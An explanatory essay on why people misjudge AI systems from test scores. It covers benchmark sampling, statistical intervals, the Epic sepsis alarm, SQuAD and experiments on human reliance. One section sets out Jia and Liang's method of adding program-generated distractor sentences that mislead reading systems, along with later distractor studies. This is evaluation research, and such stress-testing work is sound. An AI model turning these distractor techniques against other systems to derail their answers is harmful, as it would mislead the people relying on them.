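# Over-trust in AI test scores: why people misjudge where a system will fail

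## What a test score says about inputs that were not in the test

Over-trust in an AI system is the belief that the system is more likely to be right on a given input than it is. Most people who must decide where to use such a system cannot look inside it, so they rely on published test scores and on answers they have seen. Both kinds of evidence come from particular inputs, but these people nearly always need to know about other inputs. How far the evidence applies to those is partly a statistical question and partly a psychological one. Without the statistics, there is no standard for judging whether a person has concluded too much or too little from a score.

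### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The tester gives the system every item, checks each output against the answer key and reports the percentage that are correct. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school math word problems with short answers. An answer counts if it matches the key exactly, and researchers read the percentage as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items. Other benchmarks give partial credit, or have people or a second language model mark the answers.

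Suppose a test's makers drew its questions at random from a pool of all the questions they could have used. The share the system answers correctly then estimates its average success over the whole pool, and the estimate improves as the number of questions grows. This average does not describe the system's success on any one question, and it weights each kind of question by how common it is in the pool. Inputs in use, meaning the questions, images or records a system receives once people rely on it, may arrive in quite different proportions. Some will be unrepresentative inputs, which are of a kind that was rare in the test or absent from it.

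Test makers seldom choose items at random. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% took some of their items that way. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. AIME forbids calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME problems would not predict success on the same sort of problem with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

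Large test suites can have the same problem. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for searching more than twenty benchmarks for items relevant to a given use, warns that even a broad suite may contain few items that test a particular capability. A suite's description can also mislead, because a benchmark of "reasoning" may consist of linguistics puzzles or of mathematics problems, and a buyer who reads only the label will not know which.

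### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A single percentage tends to obscure this difference.

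The same percentage can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. Benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed, so the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently on another run. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were chosen for the test, so its error bars are wider. This matters when choosing between two products. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case one may have scored higher because of the particular questions in the test. Few benchmarks come with the information needed to check this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

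Even generalized accuracy applies only to inputs similar to those in the test. Its error bars account for the variation between samples from the same pool of inputs, but not for a change to a different pool, which is often what a system receives outside the laboratory.

### The same system at 95% and at 83%

Suppose a system is right on 98% of common inputs and 68% of unusual ones. Its makers test it on a set in which a tenth of the items are unusual, so its expected score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68, or 95%. A clinic then adopts the system, and half of the clinic's cases are unusual. Its expected accuracy there is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 68, or 83%. Errors have risen from 5 in 100 to 17 in 100, although the system is the same and the test was not rigged. If a share *w* of the inputs is unusual, expected accuracy in per cent is 98 − 30*w*, so each additional tenth of inputs that is unusual lowers accuracy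 by three percentage points.

A careful buyer might hope to correct for this by finding out how many unusual cases the clinic sees. That is not enough, because many different systems would score 95% on the same test:

| Right on common inputs | Right on unusual inputs | Score on a test with 10% unusual inputs | Accuracy in use with 50% unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 98% | 68% | 95% | 83% |
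| 100% | 50% | 95% | 75% |

Only a breakdown of the score by kind of input would distinguish these three systems. The system in the middle row will be right on an unusual case 68% of the time, whatever the clinic's other patients are like, so even the 83% is the wrong figure for someone with a single such case.

### What twenty right answers prove

Breaking a score down by kind of input leaves few items to count for the rare kinds. If a tenth of a 200-item test is unusual, that makes 20 unusual items. Even if the system gets all 20 right, that is too few to conclude that unusual inputs give it no trouble.

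Let *p* be the system's true failure rate on unusual inputs. The chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* = 0.139. A system that fails on about 14% of unusual inputs would therefore still pass all 20 items about one time in twenty, so a perfect result does not rule out such a system at the customary 95% confidence. (Dividing three by the number of items gives a rough estimate of this limit, here 15%.) To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the same confidence, the tester would need 299 unusual items without a mistake. These figures assume that the items are independent random draws from the unusual inputs, so 20 variations on one odd case would be weaker evidence.

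The usual formula for error bars fails when every answer is right. It takes the standard error to be √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*), where *a* is the share right and *N* is the number of items. When *a* is 1, the standard error is zero, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows intervals shrinking to zero width in this way on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent draws come to follow a bell curve, and 20 draws are not many. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations. The paper recommends other intervals, including one named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval extends to a failure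 rate of 16%. It is a little wider than the calculation above because it guards against error on both sides.

Small counts are common even in large or prestigious tests. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote, FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which held fewer than three. Two correct answers out of two are compatible with a failure rate of 78%. The same arithmetic applies when someone tries a chatbot on five questions of a certain kind and gets five correct answers. That result is compatible with a failure rate of 45%, but also with a system that never fails on such questions, so it justifies distrust no more than confidence.

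### Why common sense does not fill the gap

The tasks that are difficult for AI systems often differ from those that are difficult for people. In a pattern called jagged capability, a system succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. When test data are thin, people tend to assume that a system that did well on hard questions will manage an easy one, and jagged capability makes that assumption unreliable.

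*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a frontier between tasks where AI assistance improves people's work and tasks where it makes the work worse, even though the tasks seem about equally difficult and may belong to the same job. Benchmark data show a similar mismatch. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, was for 22 leading models, and found that the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST notes that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged what is hard for people. In either case, someone who relies on the labels will often be wrong about where a model fails.

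### Believing and acting

Someone who reads that the system scores 95%, and takes this as its chance of answering any question correctly, over-trusts it by 27 percentage points on unusual questions and under-trusts it by three on common ones. These are beliefs, whereas over-reliance is the act of accepting the system's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. It defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

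Over-trust is a belief and over-reliance is an act, and either can occur without the other. Our over-trusting reader will get right answers to 68 out of 100 unusual questions, and accepting those does no harm. Accepting the other 32 answers is over-reliance. Someone else may doubt the system but accept its answer anyway, because they have no time or no alternative. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure over-reliance they need to know which pieces of advice were wrong and count how many of those people took. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis ended up with only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those had used novices as participants.

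Automation bias is one way that people's beliefs about a system lead them to act. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. A writer shows this bias by accepting a spell-checker's mistaken correction without checking a dictionary, or by not rereading a draft because no words are underlined. Psychologists studied the bias first in cockpits and later in clinics, where physicians can show it too, despite their training.

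### The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals learned some of this from an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and kills many of those who develop it. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the alarm in 2018. It used a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model, to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's electronic record at short intervals. Epic had developed the model on pooled data from three health care organizations.

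Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the alarm at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not been among the three. They used the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%, and went off in 18% of all hospitalizations. About one in eight of those alerts concerned a patient who had sepsis.

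The gap reflects different definitions of sepsis as well as unfamiliar patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used definitions closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it was less useful to a hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, from Pew Charitable Trusts, reports Epic's objection that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients.

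A model's test score can depend heavily on which predictions are counted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same alarm in three ways on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 when every prediction up to discharge counted, 0.62 when only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis counted, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when predictions also had to come before anyone had ordered treatment or the tests that go with it. An early cut-off leaves the model less data, which may explain part of the fall. But a model that uses antibiotic orders as input can also score well because those orders reflect what a doctor already suspects, and an alarm is most useful before the doctor suspects anything.

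Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, it began work on a successor in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 with an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also tune the new model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time the results were consistent with the developer's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

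The averages still hide differences between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds did not have sepsis. The new model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the area under the curve there, 0.82, does not measure how well the model works for them.

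## A reading test, and what people conclude from an accuracy figure

Epic's figure for its sepsis alarm mainly interested hospitals, but scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) reached the general public. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored slightly above the test's human baseline, and CNN reported that "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story published by Fortune, quoted Luo Si, an Alibaba scientist who expected the technology to spread to customer service, museum tutorials and patients' medical inquiries. His forecast depends on the assumption that a system with a high SQuAD score can read.

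### What SQuAD measured

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the *SQuAD* test from 536 articles, drawn at random from 10,000 prominent ones in the English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for money, to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in it. For each of the 107,785 questions, a system is given a paragraph that contains the answer word for word and has to pick out the right words. One question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct answer is "gravity", copied from a paragraph on meteorology. Luo Si gave almost the same question, "what causes rain", as one that machines could now answer with high accuracy. But a patient with a question does not usually supply a paragraph that contains the answer.

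SQuAD scores answers in two ways. Exact match requires the system's answer to be the same as a crowdworker's reference answer, ignoring details such as punctuation. F1 gives partial credit and equals 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer and *r* is the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced. If the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system answers "Broncos", *p* is 1 and *r* is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67 and exact match is zero.

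eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* (2018) shows that the headlines were based on exact match scores. Alibaba's system scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, against 82.304 for people. SQuAD's test set covered a tenth of the articles, or roughly 10,000 questions. With that many questions, a score near 82% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the choice of questions alone could account for either lead. People stayed ahead on F1 until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

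Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) explains that the human score came from extra answers the researchers had collected from crowdworkers to check the quality of the questions, not from a contest. The workers had about 24 seconds and earned about six cents per question, and they lost points whenever they chose different words from one another. When asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. The score therefore depends on how much hurried people agree about wording, as well as on how well they read.

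SQuAD chose its articles at random, which is better practice than most benchmarks follow. Its scores were a fair guide to how a system would do on other Wikipedia paragraphs with questions written in the same way. But a system never had to notice that a paragraph didn't contain the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) presented a second version that included questions that look answerable but aren't. The best system at the time scored 66.3 on F1, compared with 89.5 for people, and a program that declined to answer every question would have scored 48.9. Systems overtook people on this version in March 2019.

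### One irrelevant sentence

Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had changed the test by adding to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The change had little effect on human readers. In one passage, the quarterback John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

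A program drafted these sentences. It changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, so that "Super Bowl XXXIII" became "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It also chose a false answer of the right type, here a person's name, and combined it with the altered question to make a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer. That left up to five sentences per question, and the main test used the one that worsened a given system's answer the most.

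Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the test used whichever of several added sentences lowered the score most. Choosing the worst sentence exaggerates the effect, and people's scores also fell under that rule, from 92.6 to 79.5. With one sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems' average still fell to about 47. Jia and Liang examined four systems and found that in 96.6% of the new errors, the answer consisted of words from the added sentence. These systems seem to have looked for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. That method works on most Wikipedia paragraphs but fails when a second sentence also contains such a phrase.

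Retraining one system on passages with added sentences raised its score on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names.

### Distractions since 2017

The systems of 2017 learned one task from one dataset, whereas today's language models train on far more text and answer many kinds of questions. By 2023 the trick had largely stopped working. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), adversarial items derived from SQuAD fooled GPT-3.5 in 10.52% of cases and GPT-4 in none. Even a small model can now do well on Jia and Liang's passages. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained one partly on such passages, and it reached 89.89% exact match, against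 90.73% on ordinary SQuAD. But their training examples came from the same collection as the altered test, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that test, as the retrained system did in 2017.

Other distractions still lower the scores of much stronger models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added misleading paragraphs to questions that require facts from several passages, and GPT-4 lost up to 14 points of F1. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on eleven datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with nothing added to the prompt, 70.8 with an unrelated document added, and 48.0 with added text written to resemble the question.

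*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, August 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length before answering lost about as much as the others. The wrong answers still came with full derivations that led logically to the stated result, so a reader who checked only whether the argument was consistent would have missed most of the errors.

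Akimitsu also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty. The irrelevant passage lowered scores by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems the models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the passage cannot lower a model's score on a problem it never solves, and such cases made up 42% of the hardest quarter but 14% of the easiest. Still, the result suggests that a model's difficulty ratings are a poor guide to where it needs checking.

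### ELIZA and wishful mnemonics

Newspaper readers in 2018 knew only the test's name and the score. People who see a system's output have another reason to overestimate it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the words around it by a fixed rule. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA might ask what made them think so, because its rule for sentences with "you" and "me" produced that question.

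Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, a role he chose because a therapist can ask basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA had no information about boats, but its users made the same assumption, and some confided in it although they knew it was a program. The tendency to credit a program with the understanding a person would need to produce the same words is now called the ELIZA effect.

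People draw similar conclusions from a single chatbot answer, and a human-like manner can encourage this. With the SQuAD headlines, the name of the test was enough to prompt such conclusions, without any contact with a system. The AI researcher Drew McDermott described this problem in 1976 and called it "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is the label a programmer gives to a piece of a program. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince themselves or anyone else that it understood.

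Melanie Mitchell, also an AI researcher, extended the complaint to benchmarks in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. Test makers put "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in a dataset's title, and people then assume that a system with a high score has that ability. One of her examples is CNN's headline. Without the wishful name, CNN could have accurately reported that a program was marginally better than hurried crowdworkers at marking the phrase other crowdworkers had marked.

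### Whether text alone can convey meaning

The ELIZA effect and wishful mnemonics explain why people may believe, on poor evidence, that a system understands. Whether a language model could understand anything is a separate question. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is what an observer can record, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between those marks and what someone intends to communicate with them, which is usually about the world outside language.

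They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which words tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, and patterns in old messages are not enough to solve a new problem of this kind.

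One reply is that people have only ever judged understanding by behaviour, both in each other and in machines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in 2022 that statistics do amount to understanding in any sense that can be tested. On this view, success on enough varied tasks, including some unlike anything in a system's training, is evidence of understanding, and a critic who still denies it must say what further evidence would settle the question. Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this argument, pointing to systems that did well on comprehension tests by exploiting accidental regularities in the questions. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense.

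The argument fits current systems less well than it fitted those of 2020, because Bender and Koller's claim covers only training on form, and developers now also train models on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code. Their opponents' reply depends on the phrase "enough varied tasks". SQuAD had many questions but little variety, and it lacked, for example, passages with one added sentence. Whether or not people think machines can understand, they should therefore predict that a system known only by its SQuAD score may fail on passages of a different kind.

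### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Psychologists use the term construct validity for this question of whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary test in very small print, for instance, would partly measure eyesight. The review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues was mainly about construct validity. Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but the concepts were often contested, as "reasoning" and "safety" are. Only about half of the benchmark papers gave evidence that their tasks measured the intended ability.

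Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's makers define the ability being tested, keep unrelated abilities from affecting the score, choose items that represent the tested ability, study the errors, and explain why a high score should count as evidence. Unrelated abilities can be difficult to exclude. Maths word problems, for example, test reading as well as arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. Poor validity can also make a system look worse than it is. A system that answered "Edinburgh" to the question about the Scottish Parliament might lose the point because of a scoring rule, even though it had understood the passage.

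### Telling people that a system is 87% accurate, or 50%

People who read a headline about a system's accuracy differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups cannot show how much the accuracy figure changes what people do. Experimenters can solve this by deciding at random who sees which figure, so that a difference in behaviour must come from the figure. Several experiments published in 2019 and 2020 did this or something close to it. Participants judged hotel reviews, tweets or photographs on a screen for small payments, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. These studies are therefore good evidence of the direction in which a figure moves people, but poor evidence of how far it would move a physician, or a buyer who has a month to decide and is accountable for a budget.

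Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews apiece. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while a simple classifier was right 87% of the time. People who saw the classifier's verdicts but no accuracy figure reached 61.9%, and those also told that it was about 87% accurate reached 74.6%. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored about 87%, so both groups trusted the classifier too little, though telling people its accuracy brought them closer to that score.

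Lai and Tan then told other groups that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Half the reviews were genuine and half invented, so a 50% classifier would do no better than chance, and people who believed that figure had no reason to prefer its verdict to their own. People followed the verdicts slightly less often as the stated figure fell, but even those told 50% followed them more often than people who had seen no figure. This difference mostly disappeared when the message added that 50% meant correct 5 out of 10 times. Highlighting random words in each review also made people more likely to accept the verdict.

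The 50% result is a little less damning than it sounds. The participants' own guesses were right only half the time, so following a coin toss would not have made them less accurate. Following the classifier made them more accurate, because it was much better than the message said. The experiment shows that people responded weakly to the stated accuracy on a task where they had no reason to prefer their own judgment.

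### Stated accuracy and experience

People usually get some experience of a system after reading its score. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach studied how the score and the experience together affect trust. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction each time and could then change their own. Different groups were told different accuracy figures for the model, and a higher figure made people adopt its predictions more often. The stated figure had less influence once participants had learned how the model did on cases they had judged themselves. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi summarize the finding the same way in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), and add that people outside the laboratory seldom get such feedback quickly, if at all.

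On some tasks people can tell more accurate systems from less accurate ones without being given a figure. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people mark 15 tweets as offensive or not, then mark the same tweets again with a classifier's verdict beside each. The classifiers were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and nobody told the participants which one they had. The study had 286 usable responses. People who saw the verdicts without any explanation ranked the three classifiers in the right order, with average trust ratings of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0 on a five-point scale. But they rated the worst classifier much less predictable than the best one, even though it always gave the opposite answer and anyone who reversed its verdicts would have been right 97% of the time.

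Fifteen tweets were enough because most people can tell for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, so they notice a classifier's mistakes. The people who judged hotel reviews could not do this. Neither can a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug, or anyone else who consults a system because they do not know the answer.

People's reported trust did not always match their behavior. Among users of the 97% classifier, those who saw no explanation reported the most trust. But they switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in only 6% of the possible cases, compared with 36% for people who saw highlights of the words that most influenced the classifier. This comparison is fragile because each person saw only about one mistake from such an accurate classifier.

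### When half the advice is wrong

Suresh and colleagues had 175 adults tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and decide which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. The participants answered some questions without help and others with recommendations from real image-recognition models. In the researchers' tests on similar images, the models were right 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of image. But the researchers picked the questions for the experiment by hand so that half the recommendations were wrong.

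| Task | Right with no advice | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling animals apart | 58.7% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Comparing crowds | 71.9% | 90.4% | 35.4% |

Participants relied too heavily on the AI even on the crowd task, which most people did well on their own. They could spot some errors, rejecting 28.7% of the wrong recommendations but only 9.5% of the right ones. The 19 participants who knew most about mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most other groups.

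Some questions came with short videos about the model, including one that stated its accuracy on that type of image. People who watched the videos followed the model's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The stated accuracy was unrelated to how often they followed the advice. All the figures were between 72% and 93%, however, so people might still respond to a larger difference.

We can also use the table to calculate when such advice helps. If a share *r* of the recommendations is right, people's expected accuracy on the crowd task is 90.4*r* + 35.4(1 − *r*) per cent. That equals the unaided 71.9% when *r* is about 0.66, and for the animals the break-even point is about 0.53. The calculation assumes that people would follow advice equally readily however many errors they met. At the model's lowest measured accuracy of 72%, the advice would raise accuracy on the crowd task to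 75%. In the experiment, half the advice was wrong, so the formula gives 63%, nine points worse than with no advice. The videos reported the models' accuracy correctly, but the advice was less accurate on the questions participants received, and they had no way of knowing that.

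## Nineteen thousand judgments about where a chatbot will be right

The researchers chose the questions in the experiments with reviews, tweets and photographs, but people who use a chatbot at work choose their own. A business owner who thinks a chatbot summarizes meetings well but answers clients badly will give it the meeting notes and answer the emails without it. How often the chatbot is right in that office therefore depends partly on which jobs the owner gives it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, worked out what this means for comparing models and ran a large survey on how seeing the answer to one question affects whether people expect success on another.

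### Two averages

Let *f* be a model and *x* a question. The model's answer is *f*(*x*), and *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A benchmark score is then

Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where Σ means a sum over all the questions and *p*(*x*) is the weight of each question in the test. In a test of 200 items that count equally, each *p*(*x*) is 1/200 and the sum is the share of right answers. For performance in use, Vafa and colleagues change the weights:

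Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of people's requests to model *f* that consist of question *x*. The bar means "given", and the share depends on the model because people ask different models different things. A new version of a model can change this sum because it gets different questions right or because people start asking it different questions. A fixed test detects only the first change.

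Engineers have long used a similar sum to assess ordinary software. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies it to chatbots. Each user has an "operational profile", which lists the demands that user makes and the share of use each accounts for. The chance of failure is the sum of the shares for the demands on which the system fails. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. Vafa and colleagues add that the profile changes with what the user believes about the model.

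### How a better model can do worse

Their example has two models, A and B. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, A scores 33% and B scores 67%. Suppose users then try both models for a while. They correctly conclude that A can do only arithmetic, so they give it nothing else. They see B succeed at multivariable calculus, assume it can do any mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question. In use, A is right 100% of the time and B 67%.

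Whether these users would be better off with A depends on how much harm a mistake does them. If they have 100 questions of each kind, A gives them 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and they do the other 200 questions themselves. B gives them 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The percentage in use doesn't capture this tradeoff because it excludes the questions that nobody asked.

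A model dominates another if it gets right every question the other gets right. On any fixed test, the dominant model scores at least as high, however the questions are weighted. Vafa and colleagues prove that it can still score lower in use, when people choose what to ask, as long as it gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. In their proof, people ask the dominant model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the dominant model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%.

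Nobody would choose questions that badly on purpose, and the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. How likely a reversal is depends on how people choose questions. Vafa and colleagues assume that people use a model for the questions they think it will probably get right, and that they form this opinion by generalizing. After seeing the model's answer to one question, *x*′, a person revises their belief about its answer to another, *x*. The human generalization function is the rule for this revision. If it leads people to the questions a model can answer, the model's weak points do little damage, because no one asks about them.

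### What the survey asked

To estimate this function, the researchers recruited English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes and paid $2.50. The survey did not name any model.

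The questions came from two benchmarks with answers that a program can check. Fifty-seven tasks were from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects such as law and chemistry. Another 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems that its makers chose because language models found them difficult. The 79 tasks supplied 16,347 questions.

In a pilot with random pairs, most answers changed nobody's beliefs, which is reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence about arithmetic. Using random pairs for the full study would have meant paying thousands of people mostly to report no change. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and included more such pairs in the next stage. The final count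 of 18,972 consists of 18,480 individual judgments and 492 majority judgments, each on a pair that at least eight people judged. Because of this selection, beliefs change far more often in the dataset than they would after a random answer.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. On the 492 pairs, BERT distinguished pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't with an area under the curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. GPT-4 reached 0.64 with only ten examples of human judgments, whereas BERT was trained on more than 18,000.

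### Wrong answers count for more

People changed their beliefs about the model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance of a changed belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, in line with the survey responses. In one pair, a correct answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would lower them. One participant explained that the model "had a problem with an easy question", and another thought it ought to know the answer to a mathematics question. Such reasoning relies on how hard a question is for people.

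People could show this asymmetry without being prejudiced against machines. If someone believes a model is right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen nine earlier answers, the usual rule for revising beliefs says that one more right answer should raise the estimate to 82% and one wrong answer should lower it to 72%. The wrong answer is more surprising, so it carries more information. A person who didn't bother to report a two-point change would show the same pattern as the survey.

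### A score for people's expectations

The researchers next asked how well people's expectations matched what eight models could do. Their measure, weighted generalized accuracy, accounts for some mistakes doing more harm than others. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a user and a wrong answer is worth −α. A user who believes the model is right with probability *b* expects a net gain of *b* − α(1 − *b*), so using the model is worthwhile only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), the deployment threshold. The user needs to be 50% sure if α is 1, and 99% sure if α is 99, as it might be for medical advice.

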